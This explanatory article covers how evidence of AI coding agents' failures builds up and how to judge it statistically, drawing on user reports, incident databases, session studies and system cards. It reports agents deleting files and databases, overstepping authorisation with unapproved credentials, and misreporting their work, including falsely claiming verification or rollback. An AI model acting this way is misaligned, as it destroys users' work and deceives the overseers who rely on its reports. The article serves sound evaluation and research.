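# How Evidence of a New AI Model's Failures as an Agent Builds Up, and How to Judge It

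## What counts as evidence of an agent's failures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database, to carry out a task over many steps. Many agents write software, and people give them jobs that run for hours while nobody follows each step. Users soon put a newly released model to work as an agent and begin to report what went wrong. In July 2026, for instance, users blamed OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol for erasing files and a live database, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. An OpenAI employee spoke of "a handful of reports" in a statement that the software blogger Willison (2026) reposted.

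Users who report that a new model ruined their work and a developer who says such failures are rare may both be right. Suppose the model ruins one task in 10,000, and users give it a million tasks in its first days. A hundred people would then have a true story about ruined work, even though the failure is rare. Their stories show that the failure happens, but showing how often it happens takes a different kind of evidence.

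### One task from instruction to result

A developer asked a coding agent to repair a program that kept failing because it could not find its database tables. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this exchange from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions, and a list of tools. If the model responds with a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file and sends back the contents. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. In the database job, the agent added code to create the tables at start-up and told the developer that "this ensures tables exist". The developer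 restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its routine only after the developer objected, and found that it discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

The full record of such a job (what the model wrote, what it did and the results it got back) is called its trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. In the repair job, the agent's final message described a fix, but the server still failed.

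Harnesses also enforce permission settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documents three common levels for Codex, the company's coding agent. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the default mode for local work, it can also edit files inside the project's folder and run routine commands there. The last level removes the limits on files and network access. A separate policy sets when the agent must ask for approval, and full-access mode combines the last level with a policy of never asking. In full-access mode, a mistaken delete command could reach the user's whole machine, whereas the default setting would confine it to the project folder.

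An agent's failure is seldom due to the model alone. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, adds the environment in which the agent acts and the person or institution that gave it authority. A complaint that names only the model leaves out the other three.

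### Four kinds of failure

An agent may leave a task unfinished, as in the database repair. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a developer wanted a dropdown list for choosing internet domains, but the agent changed only one form and left plain text boxes in the page's other controls.

Sometimes the agent damages something outside the task. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports safety failures found in the public issue trackers of AI coding tools. In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session, destroying 23 days of work.

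An agent can fail by exceeding what the user authorised, even if nothing breaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of the model at release, describes a case from the company's internal use. A remote job could not read its cloud files, and the user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the work running. The model relaunched the job with stored credentials that the user had not authorised it to move. An observer needs to know the user's instructions as well as the model's action to recognise this as a failure, because the same action would have been acceptable with permission.

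The remaining kind of failure is misreporting. In another internal case from OpenAI, the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither, and the script had contained the expected answer from the start.

One incident can involve several kinds of failure. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a developer who told an agent to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Anyone who adds up failures by kind will count such an incident two or three times.

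Users tend to notice an unfinished task when they try the result, and they tend to notice damage when it affects something they use that day. Unauthorised actions and false reports can stay hidden much longer because the job looks done. Damage in the form of a bill can also stay hidden much longer. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost roughly $30.

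People tend to discover an agent's failures late, if they discover them at all. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about coding agents. No one described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Such a collection also cannot include failures that nobody has discovered.

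Misreporting is especially worrying because it can conceal the other three kinds of failure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected. Agents misreported their own work in 23% of the episodes. In more than a quarter of those cases, the agent had also broken an instruction, and reported that it had met a condition when the log showed otherwise.

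Developers also do not mention every failure they notice, and Tang and colleagues could count only those raised in the conversation. They expect developers to complain more reliably when an agent breaks instructions or overreaches than when it makes minor coding errors, which a developer may fix without comment.

### Three claims that people run together

"This model deletes files" may mean that it can delete files, that it deletes them at a particular rate, or that it deletes them more often than the previous model did.

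One real case is enough to show that a failure is possible, so the main task is to establish that the case is real. Yan graded the evidence for the cause of each episode on four levels, from lowest to highest: the reporter's account alone, reproduction by someone else or by a controlled comparison, confirmation in the source code or a proposed fix, and confirmation by one of the product's maintainers. A complete trajectory helps at every level because it preserves the instruction and the agent's actions together. A single case can't show how often a failure happens. Zhu and Cai make this point about demonstrations of what agents can achieve, and it applies equally to demonstrations of the damage they can do.

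To say how often an agent fails, an evaluator needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, counted in tasks, turns or hours. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The evaluator also has to examine all the tasks, or a random sample of them, instead of waiting for complaints. To measure misreporting, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report per session where they could, and checked 435 work reports against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. Their definition includes small overstatements as well as serious ones, so the 37% measures how often reports were unreliable, not how often they caused harm.

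Even an accurate count of failures can mislead if it doesn't come with the number of chances the agent had to fail. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow rules, produced 8,440 failures. Agents broke rules that require an action and rules that forbid or cap something at similar rates, 23.8% and 20.8%. But the first kind accounted for nearly four times as many failures (77% of the total, against 21%), because the test contained 27,306 chances to break those rules and only 8,443 chances to break the second kind.

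Comparisons of failure rates also depend on the unit used. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 failures per developer turn in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. Developers tend to hand over broader tasks at the command line, so one turn there may cover far more work. Comparing failures per hour or per finished task could give a different result.

To claim that a new model fails more often than its predecessor, one needs failure rates for both models on similar tasks, with the same harness and permissions and the same way of detecting failures. OpenAI came close to this before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol by having it and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same points in records of internal coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also described the absolute rates as low, which is consistent with an increase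 because a rate can double and remain small. The company cautioned that its internal use differs from external use.

When one kind of failure makes up a growing share of complaints, it has not necessarily become more common. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per developer turn fell overall, while cases where agents broke instructions or gave false reports made up a growing share of the remaining failures. Those shares alone cannot establish whether agents got worse at following instructions. The researchers also could not attribute the changes to a particular model, because most of the sessions came from logs that did not record which model was running.

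### Anecdotes and systematic findings

Anecdotal evidence consists of reports that someone chose to make public, and the amount of use behind them is unknown. A systematic finding comes from examining every item in a defined set of tasks or records by the same stated method. Either kind of evidence can be accurate or inaccurate. An anecdote may come with a full trajectory and a maintainer's confirmation, while a systematic finding may rest on unreliable judgements. For example, Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, about one per 1,900 sessions, but a language model assigned the severity labels, and it matched the human experts' verdict in 64% of a checked sample.

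Anecdotes are most useful when they reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. Al Hasan and Biswas compared 547 confirmed incidents from the issue trackers with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. The incidents included 134 destructive operations and 100 cases of agents bypassing access controls. None of the papers covered either kind of failure, so a test based on that research would have missed both, however many tasks it ran.

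A large number of incident reports does not establish how often agents fail. The 547 incidents came from 16,586 public issues, or about 3% of issues, but nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed in the same period without anyone filing an issue. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has the same limit, because it draws on public disclosures and people seldom write up cases where safeguards worked. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count combines three things: how often the harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report it. A surge of reports after a popular launch could come from any of them. An empty database is no more informative on its own, since it may reflect poor detection.

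Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. The FDA, the United States drug regulator, warns in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that its reports of side effects cannot be used to estimate how often those effects occur, partly because publicity and a drug's time on the market influence reporting. News coverage can affect records of AI incidents in a similar way. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of these incidents. Its entry for July's deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), condenses several developers' accounts into one record.

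Systematic findings may not hold outside the set they came from. Yang and colleagues sampled sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. The study's 37% figure may be too high or too low for a bank's private code, and the sample doesn't show which.

The main sources of evidence arrive in roughly this order once a developer has built a model:

| When | Source | Is the exposure known? | Best use |
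|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer's own tests, such as those in the system card from OpenAI | Yes, within the tests | Comparing the new model with the old one |
| Around launch | Tests by outside organisations | Yes, though often small | Checking the developer's results |
| First days and weeks | User reports, such as those in eWeek | No | Proving that a failure is possible and revealing unforeseen kinds |
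| Following months | Incident databases, such as those of OECD and *The Agent Incident Registry* | No | Gathering and sorting known cases |
| Months later | Studies of stored sessions, such as those by Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | Yes, for the sessions in the collection | Estimating rates in real use and, where researchers check the records themselves, finding failures that nobody reported |

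## How many tasks it takes to see a rare failure

An evaluator who knows how many tasks an agent has run can work out whether a rare failure was likely to turn up among them. Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. Assume for now that the tasks are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more or less likely. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

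1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance, because some batches of that size will contain two or three failures and others none. The chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 30,000 tasks. Any finite test, including the replays of recorded work that OpenAI ran before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, can miss a failure that is rare enough.

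A single user who gives the agent 20 tasks a day will run 600 in a month and have about a 6% chance of seeing this failure. About 94% of such users won't see it that month, and can honestly say that the agent has never ruined anything.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, so the useful question is how high the rate could be. By convention, statisticians take the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, and call it the 95% upper limit. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

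p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, a hundred times the rate in the example above. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

The rule of three is best known from medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. The classic reference is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast dye that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new dye have no such reactions. The rule puts the upper limit on the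 new dye's risk at 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. If the two dyes were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores what doctors already know. They suppose a doctor expects the new dye to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure it is no more than five times as risky. Combining these beliefs with the 167 clean cases lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. They also show that several standard "uninformative" starting assumptions lead to very different limits, so there is no neutral way to express ignorance here.

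The objection has some force for AI models, because a developer usually knows a good deal about the previous model. But using the old model's record to set a limit on the new model's failure rate means assuming that the two behave much alike. That assumption can be wrong in the way a test is meant to catch, as when OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. The plain rule of three is a safer starting point when testing whether something has changed.

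### From failures to posts on launch day

If 100,000 people try a new model on its first day and give it 20 tasks each, that makes 2 million tasks. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 200 people have work ruined that day. If one in 100 of them writes about it in public, everyone else sees about two posts.

Those two posts are compatible with very different models:

| Failure rate | Failures on day one | Share of victims who post | Expected posts |
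|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

The failure rate in the bottom row is a hundred times the rate in the top row, but a reader who sees only the posts can't tell the rows apart. If a widely read complaint raised the posting share in the middle row from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the daily count of posts would rise from two to ten.

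Luck also matters when the numbers are this small. If two posts are expected per day, there is a 14% chance of seeing none on a given day and a 5% chance of seeing five or more. A first day with no posts is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even for someone who knew the posting share.

### Telling two models apart

Finding out whether a new model fails more often than the old one takes much more data than catching one failure. Suppose the old model fails 1 task in 10,000 and the new one fails 2. Over 30,000 tasks each, the old model would fail about three times and the new one about six. Counts this small vary so much by chance that about a fifth of the time, the new model would have no more failures than the old one.

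The standard formula for the number of tasks each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that if the models were equally reliable, the evaluator would wrongly announce a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 1 in 10,000 against 2 in 10,000, the formula gives roughly 235,000 tasks per model. The evaluator would then expect about 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other.

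That is eight times as many tasks per model as a 95% chance of seeing one failure requires, and the evaluator has to run that many on each of the two models. Smaller differences take far more tasks to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the failure rates. If the new model's failure rate were 50% higher instead of double, each model would need about 785,000 tasks. If it were 10% higher, each would need more than 16 million.

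An evaluator who already knew the old model's rate exactly would need only about 100,000 tasks on the new model. Car safety researchers can come close to this position, because road deaths per mile are on record. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, and therefore driving 8.8 billion miles. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night, about 400 years.

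An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would need to run 960,000 tasks to produce 96 failures. The imaginary launch above would reach that number of tasks in about half a day. Running enough trials is much easier with software agents than with cars, but a fatal crash is hard to miss, whereas somebody has to check an agent's work to find out whether it failed.

### When 10,000 tasks count as fewer

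All these calculations assume that each task is a fresh, independent draw. In practice, many tasks come from the same user and share that user's files, permissions and habits. If an agent mishandles an unusual folder layout once, it may well do so again on the same user's next task. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks per user. The correlation r measures how alike the outcomes of one user's tasks are. It ranges from 0, if they are no more alike than outcomes from different users, to 1, if each user's tasks all succeed or all fail. The effective sample size is the total number of tasks divided by the design effect.

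If 100 users each ran 100 tasks and r is a modest 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 10,000 tasks provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 0.18%, compared with 0.03% if each task had come from a different user.

Ten runs of one task reveal much less about an agent than one run of each of ten tasks, because repeated runs tend to end the same way. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, often runs each agent on a task several times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian. An agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

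A failure may also occur only in one setting. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 1 of every 200 tasks in full-access mode and never in other modes, and users choose full-access mode for 2% of tasks. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but each user's risk depends on how often they use that mode. A user who runs 20 tasks a day, all in full-access mode, should expect a wrong deletion about every ten days, while a user who never uses that mode has no risk of one.

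A test run only in the default mode would miss this failure however many tasks it included. A test that matched the real mix of settings would need the usual 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of catching it, because only 600 of them would be in full-access mode. An evaluator who suspected that mode could get the same chance by running 600 tasks in it.

Errors in grading can do even more damage than clustering, as a case from medical screening shows. Smith, who co-wrote the paper on clean records, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the programme's first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) asked how worried the parents should have been. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags even 1 healthy baby in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are real.

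The same thing happens when a language model checks an agent's records for a rare failure. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of clean tasks. If the agent fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, then in a million tasks the grader flags 100 real failures and almost 10,000 clean tasks. For a second model that fails twice as often, the grader flags 1.02% of tasks instead of 1.01%. By the formula above, it takes about 16 million tasks per model to tell those rates apart, nearly 70 times as many as with a perfect grader.

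People can fix much of this by checking the flagged tasks, though that means reading about 100 records for each real failure. This check won't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a clean result on 300 tasks puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%.

### Failures per task and failures per hour

A failure rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. Survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure, instead uses the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next hour given no failure so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−hT). At one failure per 10,000 hours, a one-hour task fails about 1 time in 10,000, while a 168-hour (one-week) task fails about 1 time in 60.

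An agent can fail less often per hour of work and still fail at a larger share of its tasks if those tasks get longer. If a new model has half the hourly failure rate of the old one, but its users give it jobs ten times as long, it will fail at about five times as large a share of them.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's results. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and counts a run as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task. Such failures are much more common than an agent destroying someone's files. On Ord's model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks completes 25% of two-day tasks. This pattern can arise when a task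 has many steps in a row and a mistake at any step ruins the whole task.

The model also predicts that an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length will succeed 80% of the time on tasks a third as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. By METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The shorter tasks were about a quarter as long rather than a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

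In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall over time. A shape of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Every AI model had a shape below 1, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at 0.37. The following month, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the constant-hazard model. On this view, an agent that has got through the early part of a long task becomes less likely to fail in each further hour, but agents fail short tasks more often than the constant-hazard model predicted.

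Zhao proved in November 2026 that METR's falling curve is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard within each task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The hazard within each task is constant, but the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easy ones, so the combined hazard falls from about 26% in the first hour to 4% in the fifth. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

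Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, because they show how much of the failure comes from some tasks being harder than others. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data, and none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For several leading models, the analyses suggested a rising hazard, but only on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

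Zhao then tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer feeds into the next step. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains and 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones. A second open model showed a larger drop when its chains grew from 48 steps to 96. Most of the drop in the first model, and about half in the second, came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

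Chains of arithmetic are very different from a week of programming, and both models are small. Still, the experiments show that an evaluator can't safely estimate failures on a week-long job by measuring them on one-hour jobs and multiplying by 168. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, also reports a hazard that accelerates as steps accumulate, with performance collapsing within as few as sixteen steps the agent chose for itself. The failure rate on very long jobs will remain uncertain until someone observes agents doing them.

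### Jobs that outlast the first week

Early evidence is also thinnest for very long jobs. If users start 1,000 week-long jobs every day after a launch, they will have started 7,000 by the end of the first week, but only the 1,000 from the first day will have had time to finish. Most reports from that week will therefore be about short tasks.

Counting only finished jobs overstates the failure rate when failures end jobs early. Suppose 1,000 week-long jobs start on launch morning and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. After four days, 39 have failed and 961 are still running, so the failure rate among finished jobs is 100%. Dividing the 39 failures by all 1,000 jobs gives 3.9%, which is too low because about 6.8% will have failed by the end of the seventh day.

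Survival analysis handles this by counting the time each job has run, whether or not it has finished. The 1,000 jobs have accumulated about 3,940 days of work, and 39 failures in 3,940 days is 1% per day, the true rate. Statisticians call the unfinished jobs right-censored, meaning that the observer knows only that they lasted at least this long. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that could end an episode at any of 20 steps, and treats those still going at the last step as censored.

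Even this method covers only the days of a job that have been observed. If an agent tends to go wrong on the sixth day, data from the first four days won't show it, however many jobs are running.

### Forecasting from a small test

A developer that can't run enough tasks to see a rare failure might still be able to predict it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to do this for single answers from a model. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. For each request in a test set, the researchers estimated the probability of the unwanted answer, which is informative even if that answer never appears.

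When each request has its own probability p of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all requests. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set will usually contain some with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows. They put the probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, took the ten highest in the test set, and fitted a straight line relating how high a probability is to how rare such requests are. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set.

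They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. When they used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one specific harmful answer, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities was off by a factor of about 300. The simpler method also underestimated the worst request's probability 72% of the time, against 34% for the new one. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

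Jones and colleagues also forecast how often, on multiple-choice questions, different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They caution that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. The test and deployment requests also came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users begin to use a new model differently.

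Applying the method to agents would take a lot of time and computing. For many of the single answers, the researchers could read the probability directly from the model's calculations. Otherwise, they estimated it by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, which is at least a million answers. With an agent, each sample would be a complete run with its own files, tools and permissions, and some runs would take days.

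## What developers can learn before release

A developer can set up a situation in which a rare failure is likely, instead of waiting for the failure to occur by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes such a test for accidental data destruction. It covers all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

The agent had to complete a coding task in a workspace where the testers had planted changes and data that stood for a user's own work, placed so that a careless agent would overwrite them. OpenAI gave each model two scores, one for leaving this material alone and one for both leaving it alone and completing the task correctly.

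| Model | Left the planted data alone | Left it alone and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote the planted data about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 (17% of runs against 12%). The two models still tied on the combined score, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task slightly more often in runs where it left the data intact (53% against 50%). The overwrite rate matters more than the combined score to a user with irreplaceable files.

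The gap between 0.88 and 0.83 may be partly luck. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 770 runs per model, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs. The test conditions may also have differed. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such instructions. If GPT-5.5 had those instructions when it scored 0.88, they account for part of the gap.

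These scores don't show how often the agent would fail in real use, because the testers put the user's data at risk every time. The real-world failure rate is the chance that such a situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the agent then fails. The test measured only the second chance, finding that the agent overwrote the data 17% of the time. If 1 real task in 2,000 puts a user's data in the agent's path, about 1 task in 12,000 ends in lost work. If only 1 task in 100,000 does, the figure is about 1 in 590,000.

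Tests like this work better for comparing models or settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's next major model, describes tasks in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases without a policy on when to ask for approval, and in 0.0% with the policy, which users get by default. Its overall rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, so those rates are much higher than a user should expect, but the drop is good evidence that the policy helps.

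### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A purpose-built test can only cover situations that someone has thought of. In deployment simulation, the developer takes real conversations with its current model and has the unreleased model continue them. A team at OpenAI published a study of the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

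1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A language model with fixed instructions checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
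5. After the release, the developer runs the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The checks have to stay the same between the fourth step and the fifth, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the model. The forecast is a rate per turn: for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that graders would find a breach of its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns.

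The developer can cover more situations just by replaying more conversations, but this is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the limit in these experiments at a failure rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, which are designed to elicit the worst cases, to find such failures.

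The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were for ChatGPT, where a failure is often a single bad reply, while an agent may go wrong over a long series of steps.

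### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as hate and extremism. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

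Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know which problems are about to get worse. OpenAI had usually relied on adversarial prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, but deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly more often. In the 13 cases where both methods could make a prediction and the problem's real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 and the adversarial prompts in 7.

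Three of the six misses by the adversarial prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the score could not reflect changes in the real rate. When smaller changes are included, the simulation's lead narrows to 20 correct out of 27, compared with 16 for the adversarial prompts. All 27 cases concern unsafe content because the adversarial prompts did not cover dishonesty.

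A forecast that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than this forecast did in 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the study's main statistical measure. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. A simulation has errors of its own, so it tends to be less accurate than a forecast of no change when the rate changes little. The developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

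Two categories show the method at its best and worst. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the rate rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.

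Errors like this could arise because people use a new model differently from the old one. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. In a perfect simulation, the new replies would show the same rates of misbehaviour as the originals. Most of the largest errors still appeared, which suggested that they came from differences between the simulated and live environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. OpenAI puts the median error across all the forecasts at a factor of 1.5.

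Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none, and concluded that no new kind was occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations (0.003%). This threshold assumes that the audit would recognise any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new behaviours to find. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

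The audit would probably have missed a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, or a common one that it didn't recognise as misbehaviour. The researchers know of only one new kind of misbehaviour from the releases they studied, calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. Their audit found it when they simulated that release after the fact. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

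The validation also left out most of the use in which an agent could delete someone's files. The researchers excluded all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. They also excluded business accounts, OpenAI employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the 12 out of 13 and the median error of 1.5 are results for ordinary chat.

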